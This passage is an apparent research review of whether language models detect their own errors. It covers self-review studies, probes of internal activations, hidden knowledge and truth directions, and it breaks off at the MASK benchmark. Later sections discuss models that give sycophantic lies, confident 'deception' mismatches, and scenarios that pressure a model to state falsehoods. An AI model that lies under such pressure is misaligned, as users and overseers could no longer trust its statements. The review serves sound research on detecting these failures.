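*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made unprompted. Models wrote code to fix real software problems and rated how likely it was to be correct, and the researchers tested whether the code worked. When a model rated the code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply.

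Ratings of another model's code had an AUC of 0.99 in both formats, so the formats themselves weren't the problem. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model that it or another model had written the code made little difference to its ratings. So having its own text earlier in the same conversation seems to affect the model's judgement more than any statement about who wrote the text. An AUC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging code without running it, so the test is worth repeating on other problems.

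*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models resist corrections to their own replies more than corrections to others'. Models wrote replies to instructions such as "respond in all capital letters". A program identified replies that broke an instruction and confirmed that a proposed edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the reply then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation. Models rejected 15.3% of these edits when they had written the reply and 20.4% when another model had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

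The comparison covered only 85 replies and could have missed a gap of less than about 13 points. The outside models also differed greatly in strictness, so they are an unreliable baseline. Even a reliable result of this kind would not rule out a blind spot, because the proposed edit shows the model where the flaw is. A model that fails to look for its own errors could still accept a correction.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern closer to Tsui's. In conversations where an assistant used outside tools, 12 models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. The two sets of errors were different, though, so the assistant's may just have been harder to spot. The models also did much worse at finding and repairing errors in their own earlier turns than at reviewing someone else's conversation, but repairing an error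 is harder than diagnosing one.

### How often do models catch errors they really made?

Most of Tsui's results come from errors that the model under test did not make. In a smaller test, Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 to 8 billion weights had given and failed to correct. Tsui then showed each model its own wrong answers in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases.

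| Source of the errors | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 6.1% of 198 | 6.4% of 172 | 9.9% of 274 |
| The same, without the two hardest sets of problems | 10.5% of 105 | 12.5% of 64 | 12.4% of 105 |
| Factual questions (RewardBench 2) | – | 5.3% of 76 | 10.8% of 130 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | – | – | 4.3% of 138 |

By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer in 89.5% of cases when the user's message contained an error that GPT-4.1 had inserted into a school mathematics solution. Inserted errors can appear in problems that the model would normally solve, whereas natural errors are concentrated in problems that it can't solve. Moving a wrong solution into the user's message doesn't make the model able to solve the problem.

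Tsui's selection of errors makes this contrast larger. It included only errors that the models hadn't fixed by the end of their answers, so the success rate in the model's own turn was zero by construction. The figures therefore don't measure how often models correct themselves in general.

Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model may have the relevant knowledge and still answer wrongly, so the true share could be higher. But some successes may be luck, because a changed prompt gives the model another attempt at the question. Asking the question again without the wrong answer in the prompt would show how many successes come from the second attempt alone.

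### Why are these figures so much lower than the 67–94% for snowballed claims?

When asked in a new session, models rejected 67–94% of their snowballed claims. Like these claims, Tsui's natural errors came from the models themselves and appeared without any sign of who had made them, but the tests differ in other ways.

| | Snowballed claims | Natural errors in *Self-Correction Bench* |
|---|---|---|
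| Models | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B-chat | Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights |
| What the model sees | One claim, usually on its own | The question and a whole wrong answer |
| What the prompt asks | Whether the claim is true | The original question |
| What counts as success | Rejecting the claim | Reaching the right final answer |
| Success by random guessing | About 50% | Close to zero on open questions |
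| Result | 67–94% | 4.3–10.8% |

Before GPT-4 judged whether 13 divides 9677, the researchers had found the false claim and turned it into a yes/no question. A model given a page of working has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and then solve the problem. Tsui's prompt doesn't ask it to check the working.

Counting rejections rather than corrections could produce a large gap by itself. In Li's study, GPT-3.5 rejected most of its wrong solutions but corrected only about a quarter of them. Tsui's models may also have rejected many more of their answers than they corrected. However, a habit of saying "no" would raise the rejection rate for snowballed claims but wouldn't by itself lead a model to the right answer.

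The errors also seem to have different causes. Most of GPT-4's errors on the snowballing questions disappeared when it reasoned before answering, which suggests it had committed to an answer too early. The ProcessBench errors occurred in solutions the models had already worked through step by step. Many of these are probably errors of ignorance, where the model lacks the knowledge or skill to get the answer right in any session.

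Tsui's test is closer to an overseer's usual situation, since nobody has isolated the false claim in advance. But an overseer would need the rejection rate and the false-alarm rate, and Tsui's figures include neither. The figures also come from small models, and the code ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study show that larger models can sometimes distinguish their own natural errors from their successes very well.

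### Does a review work better in a new session?

If a model is more critical of text it doesn't treat as its own, a simple remedy is to copy its work into a new session and ask for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 10 programs, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all, and the model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

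The table shows the averages. *Recall* is the share of planted errors that the review found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Song calculated F1 for each piece before averaging.

| Review | What the model sees | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the finished piece | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
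| Same session, one review | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session with the original request | The request and the piece | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that a new session beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used the first run. Song measured effect size with a version of *Cohen's d*, dividing the average difference in F1 by the standard deviation of the differences. The advantage of a new session was 0.52 over a single review in the same session, 0.57 over a new session with the original request and 0.72 over a second review in the same session. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

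A revised version withdraws most of this claim. Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they could not be confirmed as the model's own output. Without that run, and averaging over the others, a new session was not significantly better than a single review in the same session (*p* = 0.26). The comparison with a new session that included the original request narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057).

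A new session was still significantly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). Song included the second review to test whether reviewing again would help, and found no evidence that it did. But the model could see its first review during the second, and Song did not track which errors each review found. The second review might have scored badly because the model looked for new problems instead of repeating the ones it had already listed.

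The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the new-session reviews were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. The program also counted any finding that matched no planted error as false, even if it was a real problem in the original piece.

Song's experiment used planted errors, so it can't show whether a new session helps Claude find its own mistakes. The code ratings by Khullar and colleagues are better evidence of that, and there the new conversation did help.

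## Do a model's internal states mark errors that its answers do not?

A model that leaves its own error uncorrected, or approves it when asked, may contain no information that would expose the error, or its activations may contain that information without it affecting the output. Researchers test for the second possibility by training probes on the activations.

The idea that a model's internal states may mark errors that its answers do not is older than most of the experiments on self-correction. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network on activations to classify statements as true or false. They also tested it on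 a small set of sentences that the language model had generated.

### How do researchers train a probe?

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the models' own answers. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and ten datasets, including general knowledge, mathematics and film reviews. The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model many questions and let it answer freely.
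2. Mark each answer right or wrong using an answer key.
3. Record the activations from one layer of the model at one token of the text.
4. Fit the probe so that right answers get high scores and wrong answers get low ones.
5. Repeat this for other layers, keep the one that works best on a separate set of answers, and test the probe on questions it has not seen.

The probe itself is very simple. If *h* is the list of recorded activations, the probe multiplies each by a weight from a list *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

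*p*(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token the activations came from. The *exact answer* is the part of a reply that determines whether it is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The probes did well on activations from just after the question, less well as the model wrote its reply, and best at the exact answer. Earlier studies had mostly used the last token of the reply or of the question, and so missed the strongest signal.

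These are the AUCs for two of the models. A *logit* is the raw score a model gives a token before converting it into a probability.

| Score | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
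| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer beats P(True) in every column, by as much as 0.36. But some scores computed from the outputs do better than P(True). For Llama on mathematics, the lowest logit in the exact answer has an AUC of 0.89, so the probe's advantage is 0.06. For Mistral on the same problems, the advantage is 0.21. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds that comparing activations with one output score at a time doesn't show how much the activations would improve on several output scores combined.

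At the end of the question, Mistral hasn't written an answer yet, so the probe in that row must be predicting whether the model will get the question right, much as P(IK) does, rather than detecting an error. A probe can raise its AUC over many questions by telling hard ones from easy ones, and some of the 0.85 at the exact answer may also come from that.

### Can a probe choose between answers to the same question?

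Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that the probe gave the highest probability of being right. They compared this choice with the model's most probable answer, a random pick and the most frequent answer.

Picking by probe raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. When the model was already right in most samples, it helped very little. It helped most with three patterns of error, with gains of 30 to 40 points in some cases:

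- The model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, but the right one at least once.
- It gave a right answer and a wrong one about equally often.
- It gave more than ten different answers. (The paper's label for this group says that the right answer never appeared, which must be a slip, since no way of picking could help there.)

In the first group, the model's usual answer is wrong by definition. Accuracy therefore starts close to zero, and even a random pick would improve it, so the gain over all questions is much smaller than 30 to 40 points. Still, a probe that only recognised hard questions would not help choose between 30 answers to the same question. The activations must differ between some right and wrong answers in a way that the model's choice of words doesn't reflect.

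### Measuring hidden knowledge

Several of the same researchers turned this into a definition a year later. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure how well a score ranks the candidate answers to a question. They pair every right candidate with every wrong one and calculate

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs.

Any score can be used, including P(True), the output of a probe, and the probability that the model would write the answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* when a score computed from its activations has a higher average *K* than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

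Their example asks Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
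| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two. Ties don't count, so *K* is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its *K* is 1, which the paper calls perfect knowledge.

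"Perfect" refers only to the order. The probe gives "Volvo" an 8% chance of being right, barely more than it gives "BMW Group". All six candidates score below 50%, so the probe would reject them all if we used it as a validator with a cut-off of 0.5.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of Gemma, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used another model to grade them. When the reference answer was not among the sampled answers, they added it to the candidates.

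The probe had a higher average *K* than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A rise in *K* from 0.25 to 0.35 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would both count as a 40% gap.

P(True) was the best output score in every combination, so the models were better at judging these answers than at producing them. The probes were better still. Llama's gap is small because P(True) beat the other output scores by a much wider margin for that model. The amount of "hidden" knowledge therefore depends partly on how well a model judges answers when asked, and a better prompt might reduce it.

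For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no wording of the right answer had appeared and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

When there are only a few candidates, as in the Volvo example, the right answer would often come first by chance. But chance can't explain many of the cases about spouses, because the counts in the paper's appendix imply roughly 200 different wrong answers per question.

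Selecting the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for selecting the answer with the highest output probability. This method can find a correct answer only if the model has generated one.

### Did the probe have an unfair advantage?

The probe was trained on answers labeled right or wrong, while P(True) came from a prompt, with no such training. If the probe learned facts from those labels, the researchers could mistake them for facts the model already knew.

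To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed from the training set any question that was also in the test set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because the probe could otherwise have learned about the couple during training. A probe trained on half as many questions did almost as well, which would be surprising if it depended on memorising facts.

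They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer. For each question, they used one right and one wrong answer that the model had generated. This stops the probe from scoring well by recognising questions the model often gets wrong, or from learning to treat only answers the model would never give as wrong.

These controls make it unlikely that the probe learned the test facts during training. The comparison with P(True) is still unequal, because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions to recognize right answers from the activations, while P(True) had no such training. Training the model on the same questions to give better verdicts would have been a fairer test of what its outputs can express.

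The probe may also have learned to judge answers by their style. Every right answer in the training set was the model's most probable answer and matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were random samples at a temperature of 2, which makes a model's choices quite erratic. A probe could therefore learn to prefer tidy names in the database's style. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand came from the same database, so this preference could inflate the 9% figure in particular. A classifier trained only on the text of each answer would have shown how well style predicts which answers are right.

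Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than probes of its internal states did, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could see that many answers were wrong without understanding the argument.

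Short names probably reveal less than fragments of an argument. But Villuri and colleagues also found that marking answers by keywords created an apparent signal in the activations, because the marks depended on the answer's wording. This problem may also affect Orgad and colleagues' results, since they marked all but one of their datasets with automatic rules. Gekhman and colleagues' labels are more reliable because they used a larger model as the marker and checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand.

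### Is the verdict already in the output probabilities?

Villuri and colleagues also ran a test in which the form of the answer couldn't help identify errors. They gave Qwen3 models the premises of an argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked for a "YES" or "NO" on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning.

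The smallest model said "YES" every time. Its probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, which looks like a striking case of a model that knows more than it says. But the researchers then looked at

*m* = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO".

When the model must choose between the two words, it picks "YES" whenever *m* is above zero. For the smallest model, *m* was above zero on every question but was usually higher for valid conclusions. Without any probe, *m* had an AUC of 0.887.

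| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of *m* | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Correct with a new cut-off for *m* | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Moving the cut-off from zero to a value chosen on other arguments raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly because they shifted *m* so that about half its values fell below zero. (The 8B model did worse than the 4B model for a different reason. In 113 of its replies, it used neither word.)

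So a model's output probabilities can contain information that its yes-or-no verdicts leave out, as Gemma's did on the instruction-following benchmark. Anyone with access to those probabilities can recover most of that information without the model's activations.

This doesn't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because *K* depends only on the order of the candidates, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. The comparable quantity here is the difference between the AUCs of the probe and *m*, which was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for the largest.

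The results may differ because the logic task's prompt contains everything needed for the verdict, while questions about spouses and record labels depend on what the model has memorised. The gap on factual questions may also shrink in larger models. Gekhman and colleagues' results can't show whether it does, because they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They chose this size because the method requires so many samples.

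Even at 4 billion weights, the model's activations held a little information about the right verdict. On the 82 problems that the model got wrong, which matter most here, a probe trained on other arguments gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Do activations reflect truth or the recall of facts?

A probe can predict that an answer is right without detecting truth itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question. Right answers usually come from such recall, but some wrong answers do too.

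If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the answer is wrong, but it comes from a strong, real connection between Obama and that city. Cheang and colleagues call this an *associated* error. If a model says that an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably naming a plausible city without any information about her, which they call an *unassociated* error.

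To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities for its answer changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was greater than the average for right answers. They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from right answers.

| AUC | Llama-3-8B, associated errors | Llama-3-8B, unassociated errors | Mistral-7B, associated errors | Mistral-7B, unassociated errors |
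|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Output probabilities detected associated errors no better than chance, presumably because the model was as confident in them as in its correct answers.

Only 16% of Llama's 8,787 errors were associated, so a probe could miss most of the associated errors and still have a good overall score. But associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on subjects with the most Wikipedia views. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a probe's score on a test full of obscure ones will overstate how useful it is to them.

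Cheang and colleagues found the same difference when they trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Orgad and colleagues' results fit this account. They also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make on TriviaQA. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it repeated the same wrong answer. A repeated wrong answer seems likely to come from a stable association, although neither study checked whether the two categories overlap.

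This argument has limits. The definition selects errors that rely on the subject's name more than the average right answer does, which guarantees some of their resemblance to right answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the flow of information that they blocked, but they found the same resemblance in other parts of the model. An AUC of 0.69 is also well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

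The probes were also at a disadvantage because they read activations from the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. In the Volvo example, "BMW" looks very much like an associated error, and a probe that read the candidate answers ranked it below the correct ones. Testing probes at the exact answer on more associated errors would show whether this example is typical.

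The study also left out methods that ask the model about its answer, so we don't know whether a model that says Obama was born in Chicago would reject that claim in a new session.

### True, false or neither?

A probe with two outcomes has to place every statement on a scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may have no information about a statement either way. They tested 16 open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and others used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned anything for or against them.

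Three common kinds of two-outcome probe often classified these invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers had given the probes a way to abstain. In some settings, the probes did worse than simply asking the model.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built an alternative from three probes, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Each probe separates its own class from the other two. The method learns which tokens carry the signal instead of always reading the last one. It classified the statements more accurately and worked better on topics outside its training data. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on one without scoring high on the other.

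They also changed the models' activations along the "true" direction just before the ending of a statement. This affected the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random ending of the same length. The models therefore seem to use something related to this direction when they produce text. This is stronger evidence than most probe studies provide, since those show only a correlation.

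If a probe gives a model's answer a low score, the model may contain information that contradicts the answer, or it may contain no information about it. Only in the first case could we say that the model had the means to reject the answer. Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors look like natural examples of the second case, and probes detect these errors best. Much of a probe's success at spotting errors may therefore come from detecting that the model was guessing.

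This explanation works less well for the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out*, because a model that was guessing would have no basis for ranking the right answer first. The invented names are also imperfect substitutes for missing knowledge, because a probe might detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters, which would not help with an obscure but real town. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation for this reason.

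### Do probes work on new tasks and larger models?

If activations contained a single signal of truth, a probe trained on one task should detect errors in another. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of their ten datasets and trying it on the others. They counted an AUC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for a signal that reverses on a new task, so no result could fall below 0.5. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but that alone does not show that the probes worked on other tasks.

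The lowest logit in the exact answer usually did at least as well as the transferred probe, and it needs no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The same limit appeared in reasoning models, where a probe trained on school mathematics performed close to chance on logic puzzles.

A probe that works on one form of statement can rank true and false backwards on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on them from the model's fourth layer. When "not" was added to such statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms. The early probes had probably learned something like whether the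 words in a statement belong together, which no longer matches truth when "not" is added.

The problem persists in larger models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, which has about eight times as many weights as most models in these studies. Probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. But probes trained on other types failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

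Training on all the types at once raised performance again on every type. Directions that work for many kinds of falsehood therefore exist in this model, but the researchers found them only by including examples of each kind. Someone who deploys a probe has no examples of errors that nobody has anticipated.

Probes also transferred worse between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in the chat version of the model than in the version without chat training. Chat training seems to have changed how the model represents sycophancy, so developers may need to retrain a probe whenever they update a model. Lies are different from honest mistakes, but a probe for errors has the same problem if new errors differ from those it was trained on.

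### Is the signal specific to the model that made the error?

If a model has private information about its own errors, its activations should predict those errors better than another model's activations do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of another model that had read the same question.

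On the full sets of questions, another model's activations usually predicted failure just as well, probably because the models succeeded and failed on mostly the same questions. Their results agreed in about 80% of cases on factual questions and 75% on mathematics, so signs that one model will fail usually indicate that the others will too.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage. With Qwen3-32B added to the comparison, the advantage on two of the three factual datasets was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers. Qwen3-32B had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on the third dataset. In mathematics, there was still no advantage.

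This makes sense if each model has memorised a somewhat different set of facts, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text. But these probes, like P(IK), use only the question. They show how much a model's activations reveal about whether it will succeed, but not whether it has private information about a particular answer after writing it.

A model's activations can also reveal errors in text it did not write. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses four "observer" models to read other models' responses and tests whether each response contains anything that its source text does not support. Probes on the observers' activations had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers directly gave AUCs of 0.418 to 0.728, the lowest of which is worse than guessing. The gap between probing and prompting therefore also appears when models judge other models' work.

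## Did the model know the truth, guess, or mislead?

GPT-4 wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, then denied in a new session that 13 divides 9677. At least three explanations fit a contradiction like this:

- *Unused knowledge*: the model had the fact or skill it needed, but did not use it when it wrote the claim.
- *No settled answer*: the two prompts set off different computations, which happened to give different results.
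- *Misleading*: the model had one answer and asserted another.

People who say that a model "knew better" could mean that it failed to use its knowledge or that it misled them, and only the second would be anything like a lie. A high rejection rate can't show which happened, because in either case we would expect the model to reject the claim when asked about it in a new session.

### How often do outputs and probes confidently disagree?

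Azaria and Mitchell described the gap between a model's activations and its statements as lying, at least in their title. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined how often that description fits. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021, and three sets of questions with two possible answers each. For every question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave the two answers with those from a probe of its activations. In their example, the model's output favours "yes" for "Is Sting a police officer?", while the probe favours "no". (Sting sang in a band called the Police.)

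Because both methods give probabilities, the researchers could sort the mismatches by confidence.

| Model's output | Probe | Their name for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | Unsure | Confabulation |
| Confident and wrong | Confident and right | "Deception" |
| Each does better on different questions | | Heterogeneity |

The probes were more accurate on all three sets, by very different margins. These are the shares of right answers, in percent.

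| | BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | SciQ (science exam questions) | CREAK (true and false statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, output | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident contradictions between the two were rare, and in most mismatches the probe or the output had low confidence. Only CREAK had a notable number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there.

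Even the CREAK cases may have a simpler explanation than deception. The outputs there were right about half the time, no better than chance. A model that confidently gives nearly every statement the same verdict would make many confident errors, and these would look like deception if a good probe classified the same statements correctly. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model shows how this can happen. It answered "YES" to every argument, while its probe ranked valid ones highly. Liu and colleagues themselves think a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern a lot, especially on CREAK.

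They also tried a weighted average of the two probabilities:

*p*(combined) = λ · *p*(probe) + (1 − λ) · *p*(output).

Combining the probe with the model's output was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of the six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The improvement suggests that the two methods draw on partly different information. This fits the idea that the model had no settled answer better than the idea that it was misleading, since adding the output should not have helped if the activations held the truth and the output suppressed it.

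Another check addresses a gap in *Inside-Out*, which compared trained probes with verdicts from models that had no such training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on questions paired with correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the probe's original advantage on SciQ and CREAK therefore seems to have arisen because the probe was trained and the model was not.

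The researchers put "deception" in quotation marks because a confident mismatch doesn't prove that a model believed one thing and chose to say another, though it is necessary for that. In people, deception also involves some view of what the other person thinks. GPT2-XL and GPT-J are far weaker than current models, so we can infer little about newer models from how rarely "deception" occurred in these two.

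### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A more direct way to look for unused knowledge is to find questions that a model answers correctly, then change the prompt until it fails. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, did this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on two sets of general-knowledge questions:

1. Ask the question after three worked examples. Take the model's most probable answer and five more at a temperature of 0.5.
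2. If none of the six is right, label the question HK−, an error without knowledge. If all six are right, treat the model as having the knowledge. Leave out everything in between.
3. Ask the questions with six right answers again, in an altered prompt. A wrong answer is now HK+, an error despite knowledge.

The altered prompts ranged from mild to severe. The mildest was an instruction to be entirely factual. Others were written in the voice of an invented person, or included a misspelled story about two students who only need to pass a test. The "snowballing" prompt listed three other questions with wrong answers. The table shows the lowest and highest HK+ rates among the three models.

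| Altered prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Two students | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Mistral, for example, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific when told to be factual. Nobody gave it a reason to mislead, so it seems that either it had the correct information and didn't use it, or its first answer was less stable than it appeared.

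The percentages are shares of questions that the model had answered correctly six times. They don't measure what share of a model's everyday errors it makes despite knowing the answer. The test for knowledge is also fairly easy to pass, since a model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would get all six right about half the time. The mildest prompt contained one worked example instead of three, so part of its effect may come from that change.

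An instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9–51% of the HK+ errors but only 0.8–3.2% of the HK− errors. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the two types need different remedies, such as better prompts for HK+ errors and outside sources for HK− errors. This conclusion seems sound, although their selection of questions makes some of the contrast inevitable, because almost any new prompt should recover some answers that a model usually gets right.

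Their "snowballing" prompt differs from Zhang and colleagues' test. The researchers supply wrong answers to other questions, so the model has no earlier answer of its own to support. The prompt is closer to the running-total experiment, in which a history full of errors made further errors more likely.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models are often certain when they make HK+ errors, which suggests that these errors are not all guesses. The paper measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from errors, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the certain side of it. In the chat version of Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a first token with a probability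 of 0.9 or more.

The same questions tended to produce confident errors under two different prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27.4% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt did so under both, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen errors. So the confident errors aren't just noise, but they may not be a special kind of error either. The model may answer some questions confidently whether it is right or wrong, which would also raise the overlap.

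High certainty also doesn't mean that the model has an answer that holds across prompts. In these cases, it consistently gave the right answer under one prompt and confidently gave a wrong one under another. Each probability describes only what the model will write in that context.

### What happens when a model has a reason to mislead?

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested misleading more directly. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and aims to make someone else accept it. Their 1,500 scenarios each put pressure on a model to state something false, for example because an honest press statement would embarrass its employer. The test works as follows:

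1. Give the model the scenario and record what it states, *S*.
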